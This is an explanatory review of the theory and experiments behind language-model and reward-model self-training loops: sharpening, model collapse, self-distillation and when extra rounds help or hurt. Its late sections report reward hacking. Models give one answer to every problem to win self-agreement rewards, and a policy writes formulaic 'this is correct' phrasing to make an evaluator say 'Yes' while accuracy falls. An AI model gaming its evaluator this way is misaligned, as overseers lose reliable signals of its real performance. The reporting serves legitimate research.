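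An answer that the model would write 60% of the time therefore earns more than one it would write 40% of the time. In each round, the model writes pairs of answers, and training then favours the more probable ones. A KL penalty of strength β keeps the new model close to the previous one. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit the result exactly, the round has a simple solution:

π_new(answer) ∝ π(answer)^(1 + 1/β).

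The symbol ∝ means the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. At β = 1 the exponent is 2, so each round squares the odds between any two answers. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the model gives the wrong one a probability of 60% and the right one 40%. The odds in favour of the wrong answer are then 1.5 to 1.

| Round | Odds for the wrong answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |
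|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 5.06 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 25.6 | 96% | 4% |

The changes get smaller after that, because the wrong answer has almost no probability left to gain. If the right answer had started at 60%, it would have risen in the same way, because the update depends only on which answer is ahead.

This process, known as sharpening, can still make a model better on average. Suppose there are many prompts with two possible answers each, the model gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the more likely answer is right for 70% of the prompts. At the start, the model writes the right answer 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Three rounds raise this to 58%, 63% and 68%, and further rounds bring it close to 70%. The gains shrink as the loop converges, much as they do in experiments. The loop cannot get past 70%, because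 no round changes which answer is more likely. On the remaining 30% of prompts, the model ends up writing the wrong answer almost every time.

#### What the guarantees cover

Real training uses a limited number of examples, so the update is only approximate. To measure how hard the task is, Fu and colleagues define the policy condition number, κ, as the average over all prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most probable answer. κ is 1 if those probabilities are all 100%, 2 if they are all 50%, and 100 if they are all 1%. It can be very large for long answers, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If the most probable answer to every prompt has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003% and κ is about 38,000.

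Fu and colleagues count a round as a failure on a prompt if the new model's most probable answer has a probability of 50% or less. They chose this cut-off because, below it, picking the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable answer. Suppose two answers beginning with "The" each have a probability of 30%, and one answer beginning with "A" has 40%. The model would start with "The", which has a total probability of 60%, and so produce one of the 30% answers instead of the 40% one.

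They prove that, in the hardest cases, the failure rate after a single round is at least on the order of

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n),

where κ₀ is the condition number at the start, n is the number of training examples and |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. A very unsure model therefore needs a great many examples to become sure of its answers in one round. For several rounds, they derive a contraction, a rule under which the distance from a resting value shrinks by at least a constant factor each time:

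κ_T ≤ U + q^T · (κ₀ − U).

Here T is the number of rounds, U is the resting value and q is a number below 1, roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)), where c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its most likely answer, over all prompts and all rounds. If q were 0.1 and U were 10, a κ of 1,010 would fall to at most 110 after one round, 20 after two and 11 after three. Fu and colleagues conclude that the effect of a poor start vanishes exponentially, and that this is why self-rewarding works.

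The definition of c makes this result much weaker than it sounds. Since c covers every round including the start, no favourite answer at the start has a probability below c, and so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. In the published proof, U is greater than 1/c. The model therefore starts below the resting value, and the fall from 1,010 in the example could never happen. The bound on the final failure rate has the same problem. It is proportional to

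1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2),

and only the second term depends on the number of rounds. After one round, that term is √κ₀, which is at most 1/√c. All further rounds together can therefore at most halve the bound. Fu and colleagues also give a formula for the number of rounds needed to remove the effect of the start, log(cκ₀)/log(1 + √(nc)). Because cκ₀ is never more than 1, the formula never gives a positive number.

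The guarantee also depends on a margin, γ, the smallest difference in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up across all prompts and rounds. Any answer other than the most likely one loses at least γ in reward, so a model that earns nearly the maximum reward must give its most likely answer nearly every time. The bound is proportional to 1/γ. For a split of 60% to 40%, γ is 0.41. For 40% to 39%, it is 0.025, and the bound is 16 times as large. Fu and colleagues reasonably argue that exact ties practically never occur, but a near-tie on a single prompt is enough to make the guarantee very weak.

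None of these quantities depends on which answer is right. In the example with the wrong answer at 60%, three rounds lower κ from 1.67 to 1.04 and raise the margin from 0.41 to 3.24, so the model improves on every measure in the theory while the right answer nearly disappears. Fu and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Their results also don't apply directly to the loop of Yuan and colleagues, in which the model scores its answers out of five, because a model can write an answer often and still give it a low score.

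### The solver–verifier gap

A model that scores its own answers may be better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. If so, it can learn from its own choices until its ordinary answers are as good as the ones it picks. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) model this process with a pair of equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. They call the model the "solver" when it writes one answer, and the "verifier" when it writes 16, scores them, discards those with low scores and picks the one it finds most probable, adjusted for length. Training then makes the model more likely to write the picked answers.

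Sun and colleagues measure both by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability of the answers. Let U_s be the solver's uncertainty, U_v the verifier's, and G = U_s − U_v the gap between them. They assume that the gap drives both downwards:

dU_s/dt = −α · E and dU_v/dt = −β · E, with E ≈ kG − b.

The variable t counts rounds (Sun and colleagues call them epochs, but the model writes and selects answers anew in each). The force E grows with the gap, and k and b describe a straight line fitted to that relationship. The rates α and β here are unrelated to the symbols in the earlier theorems. Since the solver improves faster than the verifier, α is larger than β. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap alone, with the solution

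G(t) ≈ b/k + (G₀ − b/k) · exp(−k(α − β)t).

The gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and both uncertainties level off with it. Suppose the solver starts at 50 nats and the verifier at 40, the resting gap b/k is 2 nats, and α is twice β. As the gap shrinks from 10 nats to 2, the solver's uncertainty falls by 16 nats to 34 and the verifier's by 8 to 32. At a decay rate of 0.244 per round, which Sun and colleagues fitted for one model with a billion parameters, the remaining distance halves about every 2.8 rounds, so the gap would take between eight and nine rounds to come within 1 nat of its resting value.

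Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these equations describe the training curve without deriving it from how a network learns. They fitted exponential curves to the uncertainty of several small models over ten rounds, mainly on mathematics problems. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the curves explained more than 90% of the variation. This supports the general shape but probably not the exact formula, since other formulas for a curve that drops quickly and then flattens might fit about as well. The resting gap also results partly from the straight-line approximation. In the full model, the force disappears only when the gap does, so the gap would eventually close.

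A more serious limitation is that the curves describe uncertainty, and a model can be certain of a wrong answer. In most of the experiments, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 30% to 45%, with a correlation of about −0.98 between accuracy and uncertainty. For Phi-3.5-mini on the same problems, the correlation was slightly positive, at about 0.17. After several rounds, its accuracy was falling along with its uncertainty, and the same happened with Phi-3-mini. Sun and colleagues suggest that the verifier had picked wrong answers that the model found highly probable, as in the 60:40 example.

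They also found that self-training improved single attempts but slightly reduced the chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts. Sharpening would have this effect. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, its chance of giving it at least once in ten attempts is over 99%. After three rounds of squaring the odds, that chance falls to about 32%. Sharpening therefore leaves the verifier with fewer different answers to choose from, which is another reason progress slows.

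If the verifier sets the limit, better answers from outside should raise it. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the picked answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Llama 3.2 3B then averaged 52.5% on MATH, against 49.2% with self-training alone. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, self-training had already brought the model to 88.7%, and the outside answers made it slightly worse. A model that has stopped changing under self-training can therefore sometimes still learn from outside data, but only if that data is better than what the model would have picked.

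### When the loss converges and accuracy falls

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general convergence argument, which needs neither reliable labels nor a gap between writing and judging. It divides each round into two steps. The first keeps the model fixed and chooses the label for each pair that gives the lowest training penalty, or loss. The second keeps the labels fixed and trains the model to reduce the loss further. Neither step can raise the total loss, and the loss cannot go below zero, so it must approach a limit. The paper compares this to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating missing information and refitting a model to the estimates.

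The label with the lowest penalty is always the one the model already rates as more likely. If the model gives the worse of two answers a 60% chance of being better, labelling that answer as better gives a penalty of 0.51, while the correct label gives 0.92, so the first step chooses the wrong label. If training then raises the probability to 96%, the penalty falls to 0.04 and the model becomes more confident in the wrong label. The loss has still gone down at every step, as the theorem requires.

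The theorem shows only that the loss converges, and the labels and the model could keep changing at the same loss. It assumes that training finds the best possible model in every round, which real training doesn't guarantee. It also compares losses from one round to the next as if they were measured on the same answers. In a self-rewarding loop, the updated model writes new answers, and the loss on those could be higher than on the old ones. The argument therefore suits a fixed-pool loop better than the self-rewarding models for which Wang and colleagues developed it.

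Their own experiments show that such a theorem is a poor guide to quality. They ran the two steps on a Llama 2 model with about 7 billion parameters and tested it on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions. Average accuracy fell from 49.35% before self-rewarding to 48.00% after one round and 40.08% after two. When an outside reward model, helped by the correct answers, supplied the labels instead, accuracy rose to 58.86% and then 59.35%. The same model could clearly learn much more, but training on its own labels made it less accurate.

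Llama 3 held up much better, going from 80.24% to 80.99% and then 80.71%. These averages barely changed, but the last two models put only 46% of answer pairs in the same order, about what two random rankings would achieve. With a correction that gives less weight to inconsistent rankings, agreement between successive models rose to 92%. By that measure the corrected loop had nearly settled, yet its accuracy at ranking pairs with known answers was no higher than 70%. Agreement between successive models is evidence of self-consistency, but only a comparison with human labels from outside the loop can show whether the models also agree with people.

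## Why an extra round can raise the error

Nobody can yet calculate in advance whether another round will help or harm a given language model. Wu and colleagues solved a much simpler case, a linear regression that repeatedly trains on its own predictions. Their formula gives the error after every round, so it can be used to find the best round to stop at. It also shows why the same step can lower the error early on and raise it later.

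### Refitting a linear model on its own predictions

A linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. If the number is the quality of an answer, the features might include the answer's length and the number of sources it cites. Training chooses the weights whose predictions best match the labels. With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights predict every label exactly, and Wu and colleagues follow the convention of choosing the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

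The seed model trains on labels that equal the true value plus random noise. Each later round draws new inputs, labels them with the current model's predictions and fits a new model from scratch. The loop keeps every pseudo-label and does not use the seed labels again.

Suppose a model has two features with weights 3 and 1, and the only new input has the value 1 for both. The model labels it 4. The next model is fitted to that label with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives weights of 2 and 2. It agrees with the old model on this input but loses the difference between the weights, because the input contains no information about it. This removes noise if the true weights are 2 and 2, but removes signal if they are 3 and 1.

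Each refit is a projection that keeps the part of the old weights lying along the directions covered by the new inputs and sets the rest to zero. With half as many examples as features, the inputs cover half of the directions. They cover all of them when there are at least as many examples as features, so the model never changes.

### Denoising and signal forgetting

A round can remove more noise than signal if the inputs vary much more in one direction (a combination of features that rise and fall together) than in the others. Random inputs nearly always contain some information about that direction, so a projection keeps most of the signal in it. Noise is spread over all directions, so the projection removes a large part of it.

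Wu and colleagues work this out for inputs with variance s along one direction, the "spike", and variance 1 along all others. The true weights lie along the spike, and their sum of squares, r², is the signal power. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the seed labels, and let τ be the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus one. Round 0 is the seed model. With very many features and examples, the error after round t has two parts. The systematic error comes from lost signal:

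B_t = r² · s · (1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))².

The stochastic error comes from noise:

V_t = V_(t−1)/(1 + τ) + τ · r² · s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2), with V_0 = σ²/τ + τ · r² · s/(s + τ)².

The first term of V_t is the noise left over from the previous round. The second is a small new error that arises because each batch of inputs covers slightly different directions. The total error, B_t + V_t, is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true value on new inputs.

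If the signal power is 1, the spike strength is 25, the noise variance is 4 and there are twice as many features as examples, τ = 1. Each fit then keeps 25/26 of the signal, about 96%, while each round halves the stochastic error left by the previous round.

| Round | Systematic error | Stochastic error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
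| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |

(The first row is off by 0.01 because of rounding.) Round 3 removes 0.50 of stochastic error and adds 0.22 of systematic error, so it lowers the total. Round 4 removes 0.25 and adds 0.27. The total error is therefore lowest after round 3. One more round raises it by only about 1%, while stopping one round earlier leaves it about 26% higher. From round 13 on, the model is worse than the seed model, and the total error eventually approaches 25, the error of a model that predicts zero for everything.

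### How the best round moves

With twice as many features as examples and a signal power of 1, the formulas give the following results for other levels of noise and spike strength.

| Noise variance | Spike strength | Error of seed model | Best round | Error at best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 25 | 1.07 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.07 | 3 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 25 | 16.07 | 5 | 1.65 |
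| 4 | 5 | 4.28 | 3 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 100 | 4.02 | 5 | 0.48 |

Noisier seed labels justify more rounds, but the best round rises slowly, from 1 to only 5 when there is 64 times as much noise. A strong spike also allows more rounds, because each round loses less signal. When there are four times as many features as examples, each refit discards more signal, and the best round in the worked example moves from 3 to 1.

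The error doesn't always follow a U-shape. At a spike strength of 25, the error rises from the first round if the noise variance is below about 0.24, because there is too little noise to remove. If there is no signal, the error falls in every round, because the right prediction is then zero.

The error also moves in only one direction if the inputs vary equally in all directions (s = 1). Signal and noise then shrink at the same rate, and the recursion simplifies to

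r² · (1 − 1/(1 + τ)^(t+1)) + σ²/(τ · (1 + τ)^t).

(The formula in the paper's appendix differs because it leaves out the new error from each refit.) The total error falls in every round if r²/σ² is below (1 + τ)/τ and rises in every round if it is above. The ratio is below this threshold exactly when the seed model is worse than one that always predicts zero, so in this setting extra rounds help only such models.

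### From squared error to rankings

A reward model has to rank answers correctly, and squared error is a poor measure of that. In the single-spike case, forgetting shrinks all the correct weights by the same factor. Multiplying every score by 0.85 increases the squared error but doesn't change any ranking.

The formulas also give the share of random input pairs that the linear model ranks correctly. In the worked example, this share rises from about 87% for the seed model to 94% after round 3 and 97% after round 5. It keeps rising towards 98% even as the squared error climbs to 25, so someone who only needed rankings would have no reason to stop at round 3.

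Rankings become less accurate when the signal lies along several directions of different strength. Wu and colleagues show that the signal fades at a different rate along each direction. With τ = 1, three rounds leave 85% of the signal along a direction of strength 25 but only 20% along one of strength 2. Suppose a second preference, with strength 2 and signal power 4, is added to the one in the worked example and accounts for about a quarter of the variation in true quality. Ranking accuracy rises only from 86.4% to 86.6% in the first round, then declines towards 83.5% as the signal for the weaker preference fades.

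This is probably the more relevant form of forgetting for reward models, and it may not show up in average accuracy if the fading preference matters on only a few kinds of prompt.

### Evidence from classifiers and neural networks

Wu and colleagues also tested the idea by training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the first network on 10,000 images with 40% of the labels corrupted, then trained each later network from scratch on new images labelled by the previous one. Test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds, then rose to 45.0% by the fourth. With 80% of the labels corrupted, the error fell throughout the four rounds. Both results agree with the linear theory. They are measured in classification error, so the harm isn't confined to squared error.

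Research on simpler classifiers supports the denoising half of the explanation. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* analyses classifiers built on fixed features and finds that repeated rounds in effect average the labels of similar examples. If nine similar comparisons favour the sourced answer and one favours the unsourced answer, averaging can correct the tenth. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* studies a setting closer to that of a reward model, with two classes and hard pseudo-labels. It also finds that most of the improvement comes from denoising, that moderately sized datasets gain the most, and that limiting the number of rounds is broadly helpful.

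None of these models filters its pseudo-labels by confidence the way SSRM does, and Wu and colleagues leave filtering to future work. A filter might slow forgetting by keeping out bad labels, but it might also speed up forgetting, since the pairs that pass are likely to be those decided by strong, common preferences.

### Errors that do not average out

The noise in the linear model is random and enters only through the seed labels, but human labels also contain shared biases. If the labellers favoured long answers regardless of quality, the regression would fit that preference as signal. Answer length varies a great deal, so this bias could lie along a strong direction and persist for many rounds while random mistakes and weaker preferences faded.

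*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that vote on their own answers. A small number of votes may miss the model's most common answer by chance. More votes reduce that risk, but they do not correct the answer if it is wrong. For preference pairs built from such votes, the paper's error bound contains a term for the mismatch between pseudo-labels and true preferences, and this term need not shrink as the number of pairs grows.

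An extra round can also raise the error by adding new noise to the labels. *Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) studies linear models that each learn from the previous model's predictions plus new random noise. Even with more examples than features, the error grows by the same amount in every round, and no early improvement offsets it. A reward model adds no such noise if it always labels the higher-scoring answer as better, but it does add some if it writes an assessment and samples a single verdict. This is a reason to take the majority of several verdicts, as GRAM-R² does.

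### The same inputs or new ones

The conference version of the paper by Wu and colleagues is titled *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*. Self-distillation is the usual name for training a model on the predictions of an earlier model of the same design. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) is an older analysis that reuses the same inputs in every round, as a fixed-pool loop does. In each round, training picks the smoothest function whose average squared error on the labels is within a set limit, ε. That function's predictions become the next round's labels.

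A little smoothing removes noise. But each round smooths a function that is already smooth, and the finer components shrink fastest. The labels also get smaller, until predicting zero everywhere is within the tolerance and the model collapses to zero. Mobahi and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for at least

(L/√ε − 1)/C

rounds. L is the typical size of the seed labels (their root mean square), and C is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how similar the training inputs are. For L = 1, √ε = 0.05 and C = 5, the result is 3.8, so at least three rounds are safe from collapse. The formula does not identify the best round, and if C is above 19 in this example, it guarantees less than one round.

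In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet's test accuracy rose and then fell, as predicted, over about ten rounds, while its accuracy on the original training labels dropped.

If the tolerance is exactly zero, the model reproduces its labels and nothing changes, as with the reward model that memorises all its pseudo-labels. Wu and colleagues' models also fit their labels exactly, but they keep changing because the inputs are new. Dohmatob and colleagues calculated the difference for models without label noise. With twice as many features as examples and equal variance in all directions, a loop that reuses its inputs loses half of the signal power once and no more after that, while a loop with new inputs has half left after one round, a quarter after two and an eighth after three.

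A fixed pool may therefore protect a reward model from some forgetting, but fitting that pool exactly removes no noise. Real loops probably fall in between, since a single pass over the data does not fit every label.

### Keeping the human labels in the training set

SSRM adds the seed labels to its training set in every round. Xu and colleagues do too, giving weight α to the loss on human labels and 1 − α to the loss on pseudo-labels. Reusing the seed labels should make the error rise more slowly after its minimum than in the linear theory, where nothing corrects the model once the signal has faded.

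Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, studied linear regression on fixed inputs, using both true labels and pseudo-labels in training. They showed that extra rounds never raise the expected error if each round has its own optimal weight on the pseudo-labels. A round that ignores the pseudo-labels reproduces the seed model, so a longer run can always match a shorter one. On real regression tasks, the method reduced squared error by up to 47%. But choosing the weights requires additional labelled data, and the guarantee does not cover a loop with one fixed weight.

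Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens without any tuning if new synthetic data join the old data instead of replacing them. They used a linear model with more examples than features and fresh label noise in every round. If E is the error of the first model, then the error of the nth is

n · E if data are replaced, and (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E if they accumulate.

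The tenth model has an error of 10E in one case and 1.55E in the other. In the latter case, the nth batch makes up 1/n of the data, and its effect on the squared error is proportional to 1/n². Later batches therefore do less damage, and the error can never exceed π²/6 (about 1.64) times E.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories. Replacing the data raised the test loss in every configuration, while accumulating data kept it level or lowered it. A growing but purely synthetic dataset still made the models worse, so the original data mattered as well as the quantity. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates faces. The error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

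*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, finding that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) similarly finds that if a fixed share p of the data is synthetic, more data cannot reduce the error below a floor proportional to p² times the squared mismatch between the synthetic source and the truth.

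Much of the dispute is over how to define model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Two groups looked at the same graph, in which the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. The first group's stricter definition is more useful for deciding whether to run another round, because a bounded error can still rise with every round, as it does in the linear model of Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

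The share of human labels can also fall quickly in practice. In SSRM's run with Llama 3 8B, human labels made up roughly 45% of the training set in the first round and 12% in the third, because many more pseudo-labels passed the threshold. If the floor formula applied to that loop, the squared mismatch would have had to fall by about 60% to keep the floor unchanged.

New human labels in each round would address this more directly. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) studies regressions that receive fresh real data every round and proves that, for several kinds of input, there is a single best weight to give that data. How much human data is enough is unsettled. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that the effective amount needed is greater than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that a small, fixed proportion does not prevent collapse.

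## What happens when training continues too long

In published experiments, the damage from extra training ranges from a loss of a few points on one kind of prompt to a model giving the same answer to every question. The mild cases come mostly from fixed-pool loops, and the severe ones from loops that reward a model for agreeing with itself.

### Losses behind a rising average

In one of the mildest cases, Llama 2 13B lost accuracy on UltraFeedback in SER's second round, before the filter was changed. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to repetition, because the first filter kept choosing pairs with one clearly good and one clearly bad answer, and after one round the model had little left to learn from such pairs.

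In SSRM, the average RewardBench score rose in every round for all three models that He and colleagues tested. The benchmark's four categories are ordinary chat, hard chat questions, safety and reasoning. Scores on the hard chat questions did not always rise with the average.

| Model | Score | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | Average | 58.03 | 68.69 | 68.98 | 70.12 |
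| PairRM | Hard chat | 53.29 | 43.20 | 38.38 | 42.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | Average | 68.83 | 78.98 | 82.78 | 84.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | Hard chat | 40.79 | 52.85 | 64.04 | 59.21 |
| Gemma 2B | Average | 52.44 | 55.34 | 62.24 | 62.54 |
| Gemma 2B | Hard chat | 35.96 | 37.06 | 37.06 | 35.65 |

PairRM is a small reward model with 0.4 billion parameters. Its developers had already trained it on preferences, so He et al. gave it no seed labels and let it label a separate set of 990,000 pairs. Its average score rose by 12.1 points, all of it from safety, where the score went from 39.8% to 88.9%. The other three categories together averaged 64.1% before self-training and 63.9% after it. Three rounds therefore did not make the model a better judge of chat and reasoning, and its score on hard chat questions fell by ten points. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because the largest drop came in the first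 round.

Llama 3 8B gained 23 points on hard chat questions in two rounds and lost 4.8 in the third. Its average still rose by 1.4 points, mainly because reasoning improved by 6.5. The hard chat loss may be partly chance. The category has 456 pairs, so 4.8 points is only 22 pairs, and the reasoning score had also dropped by 4.2 points in the second round before recovering. PairRM's first-round loss of 46 pairs is harder to attribute to chance.

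Gemma 2B seems to have declined the most, from 50% on hard chat questions before any training to 35.65% at the end. Nearly all of that drop happened when He and colleagues trained it on the seed labels, before the loop began. Training on all the original labels gave 37.50%, so the drop came from the preference data, and the pseudo-labels hardly changed it.

He and colleagues suggest that the ordinary chat questions favour longer answers and the hard ones favour simpler answers, and that a small model has trouble learning when each preference applies. This resembles the linear model with two preferences, in which the weaker one fades while the stronger one survives. It only partly explains PairRM's results, because PairRM gained just 1.3 points on ordinary chat, compared with the ten it lost.

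Self-training does not always cause this loss. Huang and colleagues ran the same benchmark on their UltraFeedback models, and all three improved on hard chat questions after SER. Llama 3 8B rose from 44.1% to 58.2%, Mistral 7B from 51.3% to 57.1% and Llama 2 13B from 45.2% to 52.7%, but Mistral lost 1.2 points on reasoning. Which category gets worse probably depends on the data and the filter, so a developer cannot know in advance which one it will be.

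He et al. stopped after three rounds, while the averages were still rising, so their results cannot show whether more rounds would have lowered the averages too.

### A third round that undid most of the gains

In a self-rewarding loop the answers change as well as the labels, and one extra round can cost much more. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built such a loop, called DICE. It makes use of the fact that a policy trained with DPO contains a reward model of its own, which scores an answer by how much training has changed its probability:

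r(answer) = β · log(π_new(answer) / π_old(answer)).

Here π_new is the current policy and π_old is the policy at the start of its last round of training. An answer's reward is 0.69β if that round doubled its probability and zero if the probability stayed the same.

In each round, the policy writes 16 answers to every prompt. The loop scores them with this formula, subtracts a penalty for length, and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. It then mixes in some of the original preference pairs and trains the policy on the result with DPO. Chen and colleagues started from two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They tested the answers on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares them with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the win rates, corrected for length. In the rows marked "written scores", the model instead rated its own answers from 0 to 5, much as in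 Yuan and colleagues' loop.

| Model and scoring method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Zephyr 7B, written scores | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Llama 3 8B, written scores | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |

The third round of DICE erased 83% of Zephyr's gain and 74% of Llama's, although both models stayed above their starting points. With written scores, Llama ended below its starting point.

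Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause was reusing the same prompts in every round, whereas similar loops bring in new ones, but they did not test this. The reward formula may also have contributed. It gives a higher reward to whatever the previous round made more likely, so the third round reinforces mistakes made in the second. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the loop with written scores, which does not use the formula, also declined. Chen and colleagues also tuned their settings on AlpacaEval 2, using the first two rounds. This probably inflates the second round's score a little, though hardly by seven points.

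Without a length penalty, a loop can quickly drift toward longer answers. When Chen and colleagues left the penalty out, the preferred answers in the first set of pairs were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. After one round of training on such pairs alone, Zephyr's answers averaged 2,570 characters, against 2,109 with the penalty. Its uncorrected win rate rose from 10.7% to 15.4%, but its length-corrected rate rose only from 12.7% to 13.3%, so most of the apparent improvement came from extra length.

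### Repeated passes over the same pairs

Training for too long can do harm even when the labels come from outside the loop. As a comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same two models on about 10,000 of the original UltraFeedback pairs, without new answers or pseudo-labels, making one pass over the data per round. Zephyr won 13.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after the first round but only 5.0% after the second, far below its starting point of 12.7%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, it dropped from 14.1% to 1.9%. Llama 3 8B improved slightly, from 20.2% to 21.0% on AlpacaEval 2.

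Chen and colleagues attribute Zephyr's decline to overfitting and to answers that no longer resembled what the policy would write. One more pass over these pairs reduced Zephyr's performance more than the third round of DICE did, so a drop after an extra round does not prove that the pseudo-labels were bad.

The number of passes over the data within a round matters too. In a speech-synthesis study from August 2026, making 50 passes per round ruined the labels, but making ten did not. Reward-model loops usually make far fewer. SSRM makes one per round. SER makes two and carries each round's pairs over into the next, so it trains the same model on a pair from the first round at least four times. Someone who wants more rounds from a loop like SER could first try making fewer passes in each.

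### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

Outright collapse appears mainly when researchers use reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics without giving them the correct answers. In the most common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and its most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. Every attempt that matches the pseudo-label earns a reward. Each training step produces new answers and labels, so the length of a run is measured in steps rather than rounds.

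*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself improved its accuracy at first, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. In the extreme case, the model gave the same answer to every problem, which earned a perfect reward because all its attempts agreed.

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with a method in which two models label each other's answers, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B trained on competition mathematics. Under majority voting, the pseudo-labels became less accurate as training went on, and performance collapsed late in the run. At the end, both models trained with majority voting were about 22 points less accurate on the MATH-500 test problems than the models that labelled each other's answers.

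The main results in the same paper show a much smaller difference. Qwen scores 74.4% with majority voting and 76.4% with the best version of the two-model method, while Llama scores 51.0% and 55.6%. The majority-voting scores presumably come from before the collapse. If so, stopping in time would have avoided most of the 22-point difference and kept Qwen's improvement from 58.6% to 74.4%.

Two other reward signals in the comparison, both based on the model's confidence in its own words, failed differently. Qwen's answers became too long, and its different attempts received nearly equal rewards, which left it little to learn from.

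The training data also affects the outcome. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, with majority voting on two sets of problems. Training on one set lowered its average score on four tests from 51.9% to 48.0%, while training on the other left it almost unchanged at 52.0%.

#### When the judge learns to say yes

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, replaced the vote with an evaluator's judgement. The evaluator reads the model's solution and answers "Is the answer correct?". The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the model being trained, with its current weights.

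Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, at first improved from about 30% to over 90% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, almost as fast as a model that Rentschler and Roberts trained with the correct answers. When they continued training far beyond the point where accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions had become formulaic and had little to do with the problems. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

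The model learned to write in ways that made "Yes" more likely whether or not the answer was right. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests.

Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two frozen evaluators, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, so the failure does not depend on the evaluator changing along with the model. With a frozen evaluator, this decline is over-optimisation in the strict sense. It requires only an evaluator with a weakness and enough training for the policy to exploit it.

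Using several evaluators did not solve the problem either. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from the model being trained and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed as before, because the model found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted. Agreement between several evaluators is therefore weak evidence that the model is still accurate, at least after long training against them. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for as few as 1% of prompts largely prevented the collapse.

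### How one answer can spread across problems

Sharpening explains why a model becomes certain of its most likely answer to each problem, right or wrong, but not why it would give the same answer to every problem or why the number of problems matters. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), training was stable with up to 128 problems, but with 512 or more, rewards consistently rose without real improvement.

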